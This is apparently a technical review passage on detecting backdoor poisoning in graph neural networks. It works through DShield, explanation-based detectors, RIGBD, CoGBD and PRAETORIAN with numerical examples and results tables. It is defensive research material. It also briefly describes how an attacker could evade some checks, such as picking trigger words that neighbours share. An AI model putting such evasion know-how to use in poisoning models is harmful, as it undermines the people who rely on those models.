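Each masked row has over a thousand entries, so Yu and colleagues do not compare the rows directly. Distances between points with many coordinates tend to become alike, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. Suppose every attribute is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With 10 attributes, two nodes are typically about 1.3 apart, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. With 1,433 attributes, they are about 15.5 apart, but the standard deviation is still about 0.24.

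*Local Cluster Cardinality Estimation for Adaptive Mean Shift* (2025) derives the same pattern for the nearest and farthest neighbours. As the number of attributes grows, the gap between their distances approaches a constant, even if the average distance keeps rising. The gap therefore shrinks towards zero relative to the nearest distance. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) gives a formula in which this relative gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attributes, so a hundred times as many attributes make it ten times smaller.

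These results overstate the problem for Cora, because its words are not independent random numbers. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that many real datasets vary in far fewer directions than they have columns, which greatly weakens the effect. Neighbours can stay informative even when the relative gap is tiny. In simulations in *The Curse Revisited* (2021), under some conditions, a noisy point still very probably had the correct nearest neighbour even though the expected relative gap fell to zero.

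A simpler difficulty on Cora is that a paper with many words is far from every other paper. Suppose that ordinary papers keep 10 words each after masking, and that any two papers share 2 genuine words. The distance between two rows of zeros and ones is the square root of the number of words in which they differ, so two ordinary papers are $\sqrt{16}=4$ apart. Now add the same 20 trigger words to each poisoned paper, and include one honest paper that keeps 30 words because it is long:

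| Pair of papers | Words that differ | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and ordinary | 16 | 4 |
| Poisoned and ordinary | 36 | 6 |
| Long honest and ordinary | 36 | 6 |
| Poisoned and poisoned | 16 | 4 |

Distance from ordinary papers does not distinguish the long paper from a poisoned one. However, each poisoned paper is close to other poisoned papers, while the long paper has no close neighbours.

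### How UMAP shortens the rows

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) uses this difference because it works from lists of nearest neighbours. It first builds a weighted graph of neighbours, then draws that graph in a space with few dimensions (McInnes, Healy and Melville, *UMAP*, 2018).

To build the graph, the algorithm finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each point $i$. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance to neighbour $j$ and $\rho_i$ the distance to the nearest one. The link to $j$ gets the weight

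$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\,d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where the algorithm chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the weights of the $k$ links add up to $\log_2 k$. If a paper has four neighbours at distances 5, 6, 7 and 8, then $\sigma_i$ is about 1.64 and the weights are 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, which add up to 2. Two papers may give the link between them different weights, $a$ and $b$, and UMAP merges these into $a+b-ab$.

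Distances of 50.0, 50.1, 50.2 and 50.3 would give the same four weights, because the formula subtracts the nearest distance and rescales what is left. UMAP can therefore separate groups even when all the raw distances are nearly equal, but it also magnifies small differences that mean nothing.

In the second stage, UMAP places every point in the smaller space and adjusts the positions step by step. Linked points attract each other in proportion to the weight of the link, and randomly sampled points repel each other. In the example with 20 trigger words, the nearest neighbours of a poisoned paper are other poisoned papers, so the poisoned papers move together and away from the rest. The nearest neighbours of the long unpoisoned paper are all ordinary papers at distance 6. UMAP subtracts the nearest distance, which reduces these distances to zero, so strong links pull the long paper into the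 majority.

If ten papers are poisoned, each can have at most nine poisoned neighbours, so with $k=15$ neighbours per paper at least six are clean. Links to those clean papers can draw the poisoned group back towards the majority. McInnes and colleagues warn in general that UMAP loses structure smaller than the neighbourhood. A low $k$ preserves small groups but also makes random variation more likely to look like a group.

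That risk is serious for a graph the size of Cora. McInnes and colleagues write that UMAP tends to find structure in noise, much as people see constellations among the stars, and they advise care with fewer than 500 points. DShield runs UMAP on one class at a time, which on Cora means about 77 points. The layout also changes from run to run because UMAP samples randomly. A defender can repeat the step with ten random seeds and give more weight to nodes that fall outside the majority in nearly every run.

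The distances DShield measures in the UMAP layout also call for some caution. Yu and colleagues chose UMAP partly because it preserves the overall arrangement of the data, but UMAP's designers say it favours local distances and may not be the best choice when the overall arrangement matters most. A poisoned group that lands twice as far from the majority as another group is therefore not necessarily twice as different. DShield's printed formula also squares the distances, so a pair three times as far apart counts nine times as much.

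### A model trained without labels

Attribute masks are meant for clean-label attacks, so DShield has a second branch for dirty-label attacks, which looks for a mismatch between a node and its label. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to a paper about genetic algorithms and relabels it "Theory". A model trained with the labels places the paper near genuine theory papers, whereas a model trained without them places it according to its words and citations. Yu and colleagues call this mismatch semantic drift. They observed it on Cora for five dirty-label attacks, including GTA and UGBA, by plotting the nodes' positions in both kinds of model.

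DShield trains the label-free model by contrast. It makes two altered copies of the graph by dropping some edges and hiding some attributes, then trains the model to give the same node similar representations in both copies and different nodes different representations. This alone would push apart nodes with the same topic, because most pairs of different nodes are treated as opposites. DShield also trains the model to reconstruct each node's attributes from its representation, so that papers with similar words keep similar representations.

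For every pair of nodes with the same label, DShield computes the distance in both models and keeps the increase:

$$D_s=\max(D_{\text{without labels}}-D_{\text{with labels}},\,0).$$

If a relabelled paper and a genuine theory paper are 9 apart without labels and 2 apart with them, the entry is 7. If two genuine theory papers are 3 apart without labels and 2 apart with them, the entry is 1. Pairs that are closer without labels get 0, since semantic drift makes the distance without labels larger.

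The subtraction makes sense only if the two models' distances are on a similar scale. If the label-free network produced larger distances overall, almost every pair would show an increase. The printed formulas do not rescale the distances, so a defender who writes their own version should divide each matrix by its median distance before subtracting.

The second model is also not fully independent of the labels, because DShield uses the suspect model to decide which edges and attributes to protect when it alters the graph. DShield is more likely to keep attributes in the mask and edges between nodes that the suspect model represents as similar. A backdoored model may therefore help preserve the trigger in both copies of the graph. Dropping edges and attributes at random would make the check more independent. Yu and colleagues did this in the experiment that led them to semantic drift, but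 they found that random dropping made the finished defence much weaker against UGBA.

### Merging the two matrices

To cover both kinds of attack, DShield combines the semantic matrix $D_s$ with the attribute matrix $D_a$. The weights depend on the standard deviation of the entries in each matrix:

$$D=\frac{\mathrm{std}(D_s)}{\mathrm{std}(D_s)+\mathrm{std}(D_a)}\,D_s+\frac{\mathrm{std}(D_a)}{\mathrm{std}(D_s)+\mathrm{std}(D_a)}\,D_a.$$

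If the standard deviations are 2 and 6, the weights are $2/8=0.25$ and $6/8=0.75$. A pair of papers with a semantic entry of 4 and an attribute entry of 12 then gets $0.25\cdot4+0.75\cdot12=10$.

The idea is that a matrix whose entries vary widely contains more information about which nodes differ. A poisoned group far from the majority increases the variation, but changing the units can increase it too. In the example, a difference of one standard deviation contributes $0.25\cdot2=0.5$ in the semantic matrix and $0.75\cdot6=4.5$ in the attribute matrix, nine times as much, because the attribute matrix has larger entries and a larger weight. If UMAP spreads its points widely for reasons unrelated to the attack, the attribute matrix can outweigh a clear case of semantic drift.

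Clustering each matrix separately, as well as the merged one, would show whether the weights are obscuring the signal. They are if papers stand out in the semantic matrix but are grouped with the majority after merging.

### Separating the majority from the rest

DShield passes the merged matrix to HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups points by how densely they are packed and can leave some points outside every group. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, explain how it works. The algorithm measures each point's core distance $\kappa$, which is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and replaces the distance between points $a$ and $b$ with the mutual reachability distance

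$$\max\big(\kappa(a),\,\kappa(b),\,d(a,b)\big).$$

If two papers are 2 apart and have core distances of 3 and 7, their new distance is 7. This pushes papers in sparse regions further from all the others and barely changes the distances between papers that are close together.

The algorithm then links all points closer than a threshold $\varepsilon$ and gradually lowers the threshold. At first the whole class forms one group, and as $\varepsilon$ falls, single papers and small groups break away. A part that breaks away becomes a new cluster only if it reaches a minimum size. Otherwise its points drop out. HDBSCAN tends to select clusters with high stability, meaning that many points stay together over a wide range of densities $\lambda=1/\varepsilon$. For example, 60 papers that stay together from $\varepsilon=5$ to $\varepsilon=2$ have a stability of $60\cdot(0.5-0.2)=18$.

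The minimum cluster size determines whether poisoned papers can form their own cluster. Ten papers with the same trigger may lie very close together, and with a minimum of 5, HDBSCAN could cluster them separately. Yu and colleagues set the minimum to half the class plus one, or 39 papers in a class of 77. Two clusters of 39 would need 78 papers, so at most one can exist, and the poisoned papers fall outside it however similar they are to each other. This setting relies on an attacker controlling no more than half of the nodes with any label.

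*FLAME* (2021), a defence for models that many participants train together, uses HDBSCAN in the same way. It treats the most stable group containing more than half of the points as the honest majority and labels every other point as noise.

The usual software, the Python package hdbscan, needs some care with such a large minimum cluster size. According to its documentation, it does not return a single cluster by default. DShield's setting allows only one, so the defender has to turn on `allow_single_cluster`, or the software may label the whole class as noise. The `min_samples` setting controls which neighbour defines the core distance, and by default it equals the minimum cluster size. A value of 39 makes the clustering very conservative. In the package's own example with handwritten digits, a minimum size of 60 left most points as noise until the user lowered `min_samples`. *FLAME* sets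 `min_samples` to 1.

scikit-learn's *sklearn.cluster.HDBSCAN* also expects the user to state that the input is a distance matrix, with `metric="precomputed"`. Otherwise it treats each row of distances as the coordinates of a point and clusters the wrong thing without an error message.

After this step, every class has a majority cluster and a set of candidates. A clean class can have many candidates, because some unpoisoned papers always lie in sparse regions. A class of 77 papers with a majority cluster of the minimum size would have 38 candidates. Deleting the candidates in every class would reduce accuracy too much, so DShield first looks for the target class.

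### A suspicion score for each class

DShield gives each class a score that measures how far its candidates are from its majority. To do this, it trains another classification model on two versions of the graph. One contains no edges that touch a candidate, so the majority's descriptions are free of the candidates' influence. The other contains only edges that touch at least one candidate. For class $y$, training minimises

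$$L=L_{\text{majority}}-\log L_{\text{candidates}},$$

where each term is the average classification loss for that group. The model improves this total by assigning the majority to class $y$ and failing to assign the candidates to it.

The logarithm keeps the second goal from outweighing the first. Without it, a model could lower the total by raising the candidates' loss by 10 and the majority's by 9. Raising the candidates' loss from 2 to 12 with the logarithm in place lowers the total by only $\ln 6\approx1.8$, which is too little to offset a rise of 9 in the majority's loss.

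The suspicion score is the average squared distance between the candidates and the centre of the majority:

$$s_y=\frac{1}{|V_2^y|}\sum_{i\in V_2^y}\lVert h_i-h^y\rVert^2.$$

Here $V_2^y$ is the set of candidates, $h_i$ is the first-layer description of candidate $i$, and $h^y$ is the average description of the majority. In a clean class, the candidates resemble the majority, so training a model to treat them differently should not move their descriptions far from the average. Poisoned nodes should be easier to move because their trigger or mismatched content sets them apart.

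### Choosing the target class

A class is suspicious if its score is far from the scores of the other classes. DShield measures this with the same median-based ratio that served earlier to compare nodes within a class. Its denominator is called the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Take seven classes with these scores:

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion score | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
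| Distance from the median | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Distance divided by the MAD | 1 | 1 | 79 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The median score is 1.1, and the median distance from it (the MAD) is 0.1. The third class is 79 MADs from the median, and the other classes are all within 2. DShield's published commands use a threshold $\beta$ of 2.5, so only the third class counts as a target.

An ordinary test based on the mean and standard deviation would miss the third class. The scores have a mean of 2.21 and a standard deviation of 2.99, which puts that class only 2.27 standard deviations above the mean. With seven scores, no value can be further from the mean than that, however extreme it is, because the outlier raises both the mean and the standard deviation. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives a similar example in which a misplaced decimal point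 turns a length of 6.31 into 63.1. The ordinary test gives the wrong measurement a score of 1.79, and the test based on medians gives it 1,277.5.

The inequality in DShield's printed condition is reversed. It selects the classes whose ratio is less than or equal to $\beta$, which in this example means every class except the third. The defender would discard clean papers from six classes and keep the poisoned ones. The sign should be "greater than", because Yu and colleagues write that if $\beta$ is too large, no score counts as an outlier. That is true only if the test selects classes above the threshold.

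The formula also omits the constant 1.4826, by which Rousseeuw and Hubert multiply the MAD so that it matches the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Without this factor, a threshold of 2.5 corresponds to about 1.7 standard deviations, and around 9% of clean classes would exceed it instead of about 1%. Adding the factor in the example lowers the third class's ratio from 79 to about 53 and changes nothing else important.

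### Where the procedure goes wrong

Clean but unusual papers are the most common source of errors. A theory paper may have a rare topic, and a small group of papers on one subtopic can sit apart from the rest in UMAP's layout, as poisoned papers do. If a class has three subtopics of about 26 papers each, no subtopic reaches the minimum cluster size, and HDBSCAN may keep two and label the third as noise. DShield returns such papers to the training set if their class is not a target. In the target class, it removes them along with the poisoned ones, so if 10 of 38 candidates are poisoned, nearly three quarters of the removed papers are clean. The defender can recognise this by listing the candidates' highest-scored words. Poisoned papers should share words unrelated to the topic, isolated clean papers share few words, and papers on one subtopic share words that make sense together.

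Small classes make every step less reliable. With the 20 labels per class that Kipf and Welling used, the minimum cluster size is 11 papers, and each paper has only 19 possible neighbours in UMAP. Moving one or two papers can then change which group is the majority. If this is happening, the list of candidates will change from one random seed to the next.

If poisoned nodes outnumber clean ones in a class, they form the majority cluster and the clean nodes become the candidates. Ten poisoned papers are far from a majority in a class of 77, but they would be half of a class of 20. In the tests on OGBN-arXiv, the attacker poisoned 160 nodes, which would be a majority in any class with fewer than 320 labelled nodes. The suspicion score may still be high, since it measures only the distance between the groups, so a defender should read a few papers from both the majority and the candidates. If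 the majority papers share odd words and the candidates look like typical members of the class, the two groups may have been reversed.

Multiple targets are less of a problem when there are many classes, because the median tolerates outliers in almost half of the scores. If three of seven classes have scores of 8, 8.5 and 9 and the others stay near 1, all three stand out. With three classes, as on PubMed, two targets are a majority. Scores of 1.0, 9.0 and 8.5 have a median of 8.5 and a MAD of 0.5, so the clean class is 15 MADs from the median and the test selects it as the target. A defender can avoid this mistake by selecting only unusually high scores, but would then find no target.

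With two classes, such as legal and illegal transactions, the test cannot select either one, because the median lies halfway between the two scores and both are exactly one deviation from it. However, Yu and colleagues report good results against two target classes on PubMed and for a version of DShield on PROTEINS, a two-class collection of graphs. The corrected formula alone does not explain these results, so the released software may handle such cases differently. In a graph with few classes, it is safer to examine the candidates in each class directly than to rely on comparing classes.

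The procedure can also identify a target class in a graph with no poisoned nodes. HDBSCAN usually leaves some candidates in a clean class, and the MAD test compares classes only with each other, not with a fixed standard for a harmless score. With seven clean classes and a 9% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one half. With three classes, the test selects one whenever the larger gap between neighbouring scores is more than 2.5 times the smaller. If the three scores were drawn at random from a uniform distribution, this would happen 57% of the time. If most classes have no candidates and the software gives them a score of zero, the MAD is also zero and the test requires division by zero.

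A control group helps to distinguish a false alarm from a real target. The defender can draw as many random papers from the majority cluster as there are candidates, and compute the suspicion score as if they were the candidates. Training pushes any chosen group away from the majority to some extent, so even harmless papers will score above zero. Repeating this 20 times gives a range of scores for harmless papers in that class. If the real candidates score within the range, the defender has no good reason to remove them. A score above the range shows that the candidates are unusual, though they may still be harmless papers on a rare topic.

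## Cross-checking with other detectors

Attribute scores produce a list of suspicious nodes, many of which may be clean. In the earlier example, a Cora class of 77 papers had 38 candidates, only 10 of them poisoned. Suppose a second detector catches 90% of poisoned papers and wrongly flags 3% of clean ones. On average, the two lists would then share nine poisoned papers and less than one of the 28 clean candidates.

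Cross-checking works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. A clean paper on a rare topic has unusual words, so a second check that also relies on words will probably flag it again. A trigger that works by closing a ReLU gate may escape every check based on gradients. The second detector should measure something else, such as how a prediction changes when the defender removes an edge, or how well a paper's words match those of its neighbours.

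### Early checks based on explanations

The first detectors of graph backdoors also used importance scores, but mostly for edges. They dealt with graph classification, in which a model labels a whole graph, such as a molecule. The trigger is a small subgraph planted in some of the training graphs.

*Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* (Jiang and Li, 2022) is based on the idea that a trigger affects a prediction more than any genuine part of the graph does. It uses two measures, fidelity and infidelity. Fidelity is the fall in the predicted probability when the defender removes the most important edges, and infidelity is the fall when the defender keeps only those edges. Suppose a model gives a triggered molecule a probability of 0.95 for the target class. If the probability is 0.15 without the trigger's edges and 0.93 with only those edges, fidelity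 is 0.80 and infidelity is 0.02. In a clean molecule the evidence is usually more spread out, so fidelity is lower and infidelity is higher.

The defender computes this kind of score for a small set of clean graphs and uses the highest value as the threshold. If a new graph scores above it, the defender deletes the graph's most important edges and runs the model again. The number of edges to delete depends on how evenly the importance is spread, because a trigger with 80 edges has less influence per edge than one with 10. Jiang and Li report that attack success fell considerably on three datasets.

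The false alarm rate depends on the size of the clean set. If a new clean graph resembles the $n$ graphs in that set, its score exceeds their maximum with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is about 5% for 20 graphs and 1% for 100. In Yu and colleagues' setting, the defender has no trusted clean data and so can't set this threshold.

*XGBD* (2023), by Guan, Du and Liu, applied a similar idea to the training graphs. For each graph, the defender finds a small explanatory subgraph and tests whether it alone determines the prediction, as a trigger would. Guan, Du and Liu report good detection on three datasets. They list two drawbacks: scanning the training graphs one at a time is slow for a large dataset, and the defender has to set the threshold by hand.

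An explanatory subgraph doesn't always contain the trigger. Downer, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Securing GNNs*, used GNNExplainer on one backdoored graph from each of several datasets. It kept all six trigger edges in one graph and five in another, but only one of six in a third. They therefore combined seven measurements:

| Measurement | How the defender obtains it | Expected in a backdoored graph |
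|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | Highest class probability | Higher |
| Explainability | Fidelity minus infidelity | Higher |
| Connectivity | Links between nodes in the explanation | More |
| Degree variance of the explanation | Spread in the number of links per node | Different from clean graphs |
| Degree variance of the whole graph | The same, for all nodes | Often higher |
| Elbow | Step at which the explainer's loss falls fastest | Earlier |
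| Curvature | Rescaled loss at that step | Higher |

The last two expectations reversed when the trigger had only two nodes. The best F1 scores were 0.906 for random triggers and 0.842 for triggers designed to evade the detector. F1 combines the share of backdoored graphs that were flagged with the share of flagged graphs that were backdoored.

This method also needs clean graphs to show which values are normal, and one of Downer and colleagues' examples used 28. A new clean graph has a 1 in 29 chance of exceeding all 28 on a given measurement, and up to a 24% chance of doing so on at least one of the seven measurements. Requiring several measurements to agree is therefore safer.

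These methods add little to attribute scores when the trigger is in a node's attributes. Connectivity and the two degree variances describe the shape of a subgraph, and a trigger of this kind has no subgraph. Fidelity can be computed for attributes, but this is almost the same test as deleting the top-scored words and measuring the margin drop.

Later work has mostly moved on from whole-graph detectors. Yang and colleagues left them out of their comparison because its task was to find poisoned nodes, not poisoned graphs. *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classes XGBD and the method of Downer and colleagues as ways to find a backdoor but not remove it.

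### Explanations for single nodes

*E-SAGE* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends the use of explanations to node classification. It gives every edge near a node a weight of 1 and uses integrated gradients to score each edge's contribution to the node's prediction. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, the defender cuts that edge and recomputes the scores. The defender can repeat this until a quarter of the node's edges are gone, though a node with few edges may still lose one.

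The threshold depends on the number of links $d$:

$$\beta(d)=0.45+\frac{0.35}{1+e^{1.2(d-3.5)}}.$$

The threshold is about 0.78 for a node with one link and 0.45 for a node with ten. The higher threshold protects nodes with few links, which lose the most information when the defender cuts a genuine edge.

Yuan and colleagues found that when an attacker attaches several triggers to a node, some of the harmful edges make others look unimportant. Cutting edges repeatedly deals with this form of saturation, because removing the first edge exposes the next. The same approach could help with attribute triggers, since deleting one group of words and recomputing the scores may reveal other groups.

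E-SAGE needs no clean data and runs when the model makes a prediction. UGBA is an attack that adds nodes resembling their neighbours. Averaged over three kinds of network, E-SAGE reduced UGBA's success rate from 80.13% to 6.06% on Cora and from 97.63% to 0.07% on Flickr. However, it lowered the accuracy of an unattacked Cora model from 82.88% to 77.65%.

Pruning edges can't remove a trigger from a node's own attributes. In *GDetox*, Sui, Zhang and colleagues tested E-SAGE against CGBR, an attack that alters node attributes. On four graphs, CGBR succeeded 40% to 82% of the time without a defence and 17% to 29% of the time with E-SAGE.

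DMGNN, which Sui, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses counterfactual explanations, which identify changes to the input that would change the prediction. An example is "without this edge, the model would classify the paper as 'Genetic Algorithms'". According to Zhao and colleagues, DMGNN generates graphs with different amounts of perturbation and uses a denoising model to find the nodes or edges that cause a change of class. In their tests of DMGNN against three attacks that add nodes, the attacks still succeeded 0.5% to 2.5% of the time.

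Zhao and colleagues consider DMGNN unable to handle clean-label attacks, and give no figures for it on those attacks. A poisoned theory paper usually stays in "Theory" when the trigger is removed, so a method that relies on a change of class misses it. Zhao and colleagues make the same objection to RIGBD, the edge-dropping method mentioned earlier, but RIGBD measures changes in the class probabilities, which can shift even when the predicted class stays the same.

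### Dropping edges at random

In most attacks that add nodes, an edge connects the trigger to the poisoned node. Removing that edge removes the trigger's effect, so the prediction should change sharply. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) bases its defense, RIGBD, on this change.

"Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense" (RIGBD) first tried removing each edge in turn. This takes too long on dense graphs, and it fails if two edges connect the trigger to the node, because one of them always remains. RIGBD instead deletes each edge with a probability of one half and runs the model, repeating this 20 times and starting from the full graph each time. A single trigger edge is missing in about 10 of the runs. Two trigger edges are both missing in about five, and the chance that no run removes both is $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%.

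The score for node $i$ adds up the changes in its predicted probabilities:

$$s(i)=\sum_{k=1}^{20}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i,\,p_i^{(k)}\big).$$

Here $p_i$ is the prediction with all edges, $p_i^{(k)}$ is the prediction in run $k$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are equal. In a model with two classes, the divergence is 2.91 if dropping the trigger lowers the probability of the target class from 0.99 to 0.05, as it might for a relabelled paper. If the probability falls only to 0.90, as it might in a clean-label attack, the divergence is 0.07, about 40 times smaller. Whether that is enough to detect the attack depends on how much the predictions for clean nodes vary.

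To choose the target class, RIGBD ranks the labelled nodes by score and takes the label of the top one. It then goes down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and treats the nodes above that point as poisoned. This method requires no clean data, but it selects a target class even in a clean graph because some node always ranks first, although the list of suspects may then be very short.

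On OGBN-arXiv, between 90% and 96% of the nodes that RIGBD flagged were poisoned, and it found between 85% and 96% of all poisoned nodes. After retraining, attack success was at most 0.34% for three attacks on six graphs. Other teams found much higher rates with RIGBD in place:

| Attack and graph | Zhang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
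| GTA, Cora | 0.00% | 5.90% | 9.74% | 57.69% |
| UGBA, Cora | 0.01% | 7.20% | 13.21% | 92.53% |
| DPGBA, Cora | 0.01% | 12.30% | 12.40% | 75.48% |
| GTA, OGBN-arXiv | 0.01% | 6.50% | 0.00% | 94.64% |
| UGBA, OGBN-arXiv | 0.01% | 8.20% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DPGBA, OGBN-arXiv | 0.00% | 11.40% | 0.02% | 61.48% |

DPGBA's added nodes imitate the graph's ordinary nodes, which makes them hard to find as outliers. The number of poisoned nodes explains only part of the disagreement. On Cora, the first and third teams poisoned 40 nodes and the other two poisoned 10. But on OGBN-arXiv, three of the teams poisoned 565 nodes and still got very different results. Yang and colleagues tuned each attack for strength before applying a defence, which may explain some of the gap. All three later teams were also comparing RIGBD with their own methods. Because the results vary so much, a defender would benefit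 from planting a known trigger in a copy of the graph and checking whether RIGBD finds it.

### Why dropping edges misses altered attributes

RIGBD fails most clearly against SPEAR, the attack that changes about 2% of a node's attributes and adds no nodes or edges. Pan and colleagues found that SPEAR's success rate stayed above 60% on all four graphs they tested, because dropping edges changed predictions for poisoned nodes no more than for clean ones.

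This follows from how RIGBD measures the effect of dropped edges. It leaves out each node's connection to itself, so a prediction depends on what arrives from the neighbours. In a two-layer network, a paper's own words can then influence its prediction only by passing to a neighbour and back. In the earlier example of a paper with three neighbours, each neighbour returns the trigger with a weight of 1/36. Dropping one or two of those edges still leaves a route for the trigger. If a run drops all three, RIGBD restores them, so the trigger is never completely absent.

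Edge dropping can help identify the type of trigger. For a flagged paper, the defender can first delete the top-scored words and measure how far the margin falls, then restore the words, drop the paper's edges and measure again. A large fall only when the words are deleted suggests altered attributes, while a large fall only when the edges are dropped suggests added nodes. Both falls may be small in a clean-label attack, so it is better to compare them with those for other papers in the class than to look for a change in the predicted class.

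### Comparing a node with its neighbours

Papers tend to resemble the papers they cite, and altering a paper's row of attributes can disturb that resemblance. CoGBD, a defence by Pan and colleagues, uses this disturbance as its signal. It measures resemblance with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two rows have the same proportions and 0 when they share no words.

In the four-attribute example, paper $v$ has the row (1, 0, 1, 1) and its neighbours' rows add up to (1, 2, 1, 0). The similarity is

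$$\frac{1\cdot1+0\cdot2+1\cdot1+1\cdot0}{\sqrt3\,\sqrt6}\approx0.47.$$

Without the trigger word, the similarity would be 0.58. The trigger lowers it by making $v$'s row longer without adding anything the neighbours share.

Pan and colleagues report these average similarities for SPEAR, along with its success rate after each defence:

| Graph | Attributes altered | Similarity of clean nodes | Similarity of poisoned nodes | Success with RIGBD | Success with CoGBD |
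|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 29 of 1,433 | 0.176 | 0.121 | 62.28% | 0.00% |
| PubMed | 10 of 500 | 0.264 | 0.089 | 89.95% | 7.27% |
| Flickr | 10 of 500 | 0.320 | 0.310 | 99.99% | 0.00% |
| OGBN-arXiv | 5 of 128 | 0.814 | 0.085 | 96.61% | 0.00% |

The Cora figures are close to what a simple count predicts. Adding 29 words to a paper that has 18 multiplies the length of its row by $\sqrt{47/18}$, or 1.62. If the neighbours have none of the added words, the similarity should fall from 0.176 to about 0.109, and the measured value was 0.121.

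The fall from 0.81 to 0.09 on OGBN-arXiv is far too large to result from changing five of 128 entries to values of ordinary size. The altered values must be much larger than the rest, so a defender might find them by looking for extreme entries in each column.

### What a small gap means

On Flickr, the average similarity of clean and poisoned nodes differs by only 0.01. A gap this small is useful only if similarity varies little from node to node. If similarity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 for both groups, and the defender flags the 3% of nodes with the lowest similarity, the list will contain about 3.8% of the poisoned nodes. That is 6 of the 160 in the test by Pan and colleagues, compared with about 5 in a random list of the same length. The list would have over 2,100 nodes, nearly all of them clean.

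The gap on OGBN-arXiv, by contrast, is large enough that the same rule would catch about 96% of the poisoned nodes even with a standard deviation of 0.2.

CoGBD nevertheless reduced SPEAR's success to zero on Flickr, and it does use more than the raw similarity. It trains a network to reconstruct each node's attributes $x_i$ and the sum of its neighbours' attributes $m_i$. The reconstructions are $\hat x_i$ and $\hat m_i$, and the node's score is

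$$e_i=\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert m_i-\hat m_i\rVert^2+\beta\lVert x_i-\hat m_i\rVert^2.$$

The first term is large when a node's attributes form an unusual combination, the second when its neighbourhood is unusual, and the third when the two don't match. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are hyperparameters. Most nodes are clean, so the network mainly learns clean patterns and reconstructs other patterns badly. An altered row might therefore have a large first term even if its similarity to its neighbours is normal.

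The zero success rate doesn't prove that this happened on Flickr, because a special retraining step also contributed to it. SPEAR's backdoor on Flickr seems unusually easy to remove during training. ABL, a defence from image research that doesn't compare nodes with their neighbours, cut SPEAR's success rate there to 20% but left it above 93% on the other three graphs.

CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the highest scores by default, regardless of how many are poisoned. On OGBN-arXiv, this means about 4,060 of some 135,000 training nodes. CoGBD found all 565 nodes poisoned by SPEAR, but at least 86% of the flagged nodes must have been clean. The method therefore works better for confirming a short list of candidates than for producing one.

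Pan and colleagues also give a theorem that any effective attack lowers the average similarity of poisoned nodes, but a lower average can still be useless for detection, as the Flickr example shows. An attacker can also try to keep the similarity high. If the trigger word in paper $v$ were "proof", which both neighbours contain, the similarity would rise from 0.58 to 0.94. Such a word might make a weak trigger, since many clean papers contain it, but an attacker could look for words that are common around the poisoned nodes and rare elsewhere. UGBA already does something similar with added nodes, whose average similarity on OGBN-arXiv was 0.80, compared with 0.83 for clean nodes.

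CoGBD finds suspicious nodes without labels or clean data. Its main advantage as a second check is that its scores don't come from the suspect classifier, so a closed gate or a saturated loss can't make it miss a trigger. For the same reason, the scores don't show whether the classifier relies on an unusual row, and a badly scanned paper may get the same score as a poisoned one. Attribute scores can separate the two, since deleting the odd words should lower the margin more in the poisoned paper.

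### Looking for groups of added nodes

Yang and colleagues designed PRAETORIAN to defend against triggers made of added nodes. To change a prediction, such a trigger must have enough influence on the poisoned node. The attacker can spread this influence over many added nodes or concentrate it in a few, and PRAETORIAN has a score for each case.

PRAETORIAN's first score measures correlation within the trigger. The defender hides a node's attributes and has a trained network reconstruct them from the surrounding graph. A trigger repeated across the graph is easy to memorise, so the network reconstructs the trigger nodes' attributes unusually well. CoGBD instead treats poor reconstruction as the warning sign, because it compares a node's visible attributes with patterns learned mostly from clean nodes. Both tests can flag the same trigger, since a copied pattern can be both repetitive and unlike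 its surroundings.

The second score measures a node's influence on its neighbours. The defender hides the node's attributes, runs the classifier again and averages the change in the neighbours' predictions. The defender needs both scores. On OGBN-arXiv, GTA still had a success rate of 95.99% when only the correlation score was used, and DPGBA had a rate of 92.65% with only the influence score. Using both scores reduced the rate to zero for each attack.

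PRAETORIAN combines the scores, passes them along the edges so that triggers raise the scores of the poisoned nodes they are attached to, and ranks the labelled nodes. It finds the largest gap in the top 10% of the ranking and keeps the nodes above it. It then groups these nodes by label and discards any group with fewer than five. If no group is left, it takes no action.

That last rule makes PRAETORIAN a useful check on whether there is an attack. DShield's comparison between classes and RIGBD's ranking can both select a target in a clean graph. On unattacked graphs, PRAETORIAN flagged no nodes on Cora or Flickr, and an average of 2.2 nodes on PubMed and 3.2 on OGBN-arXiv. PRAETORIAN needs no clean data, but scoring took 26 minutes on OGBN-arXiv.

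Across four attacks and four graphs, Yang and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 0.55% with PRAETORIAN and 55.40% with RIGBD. On average, 98.5% of the labelled nodes that PRAETORIAN flagged were poisoned, and it found 94.6% of all poisoned nodes.

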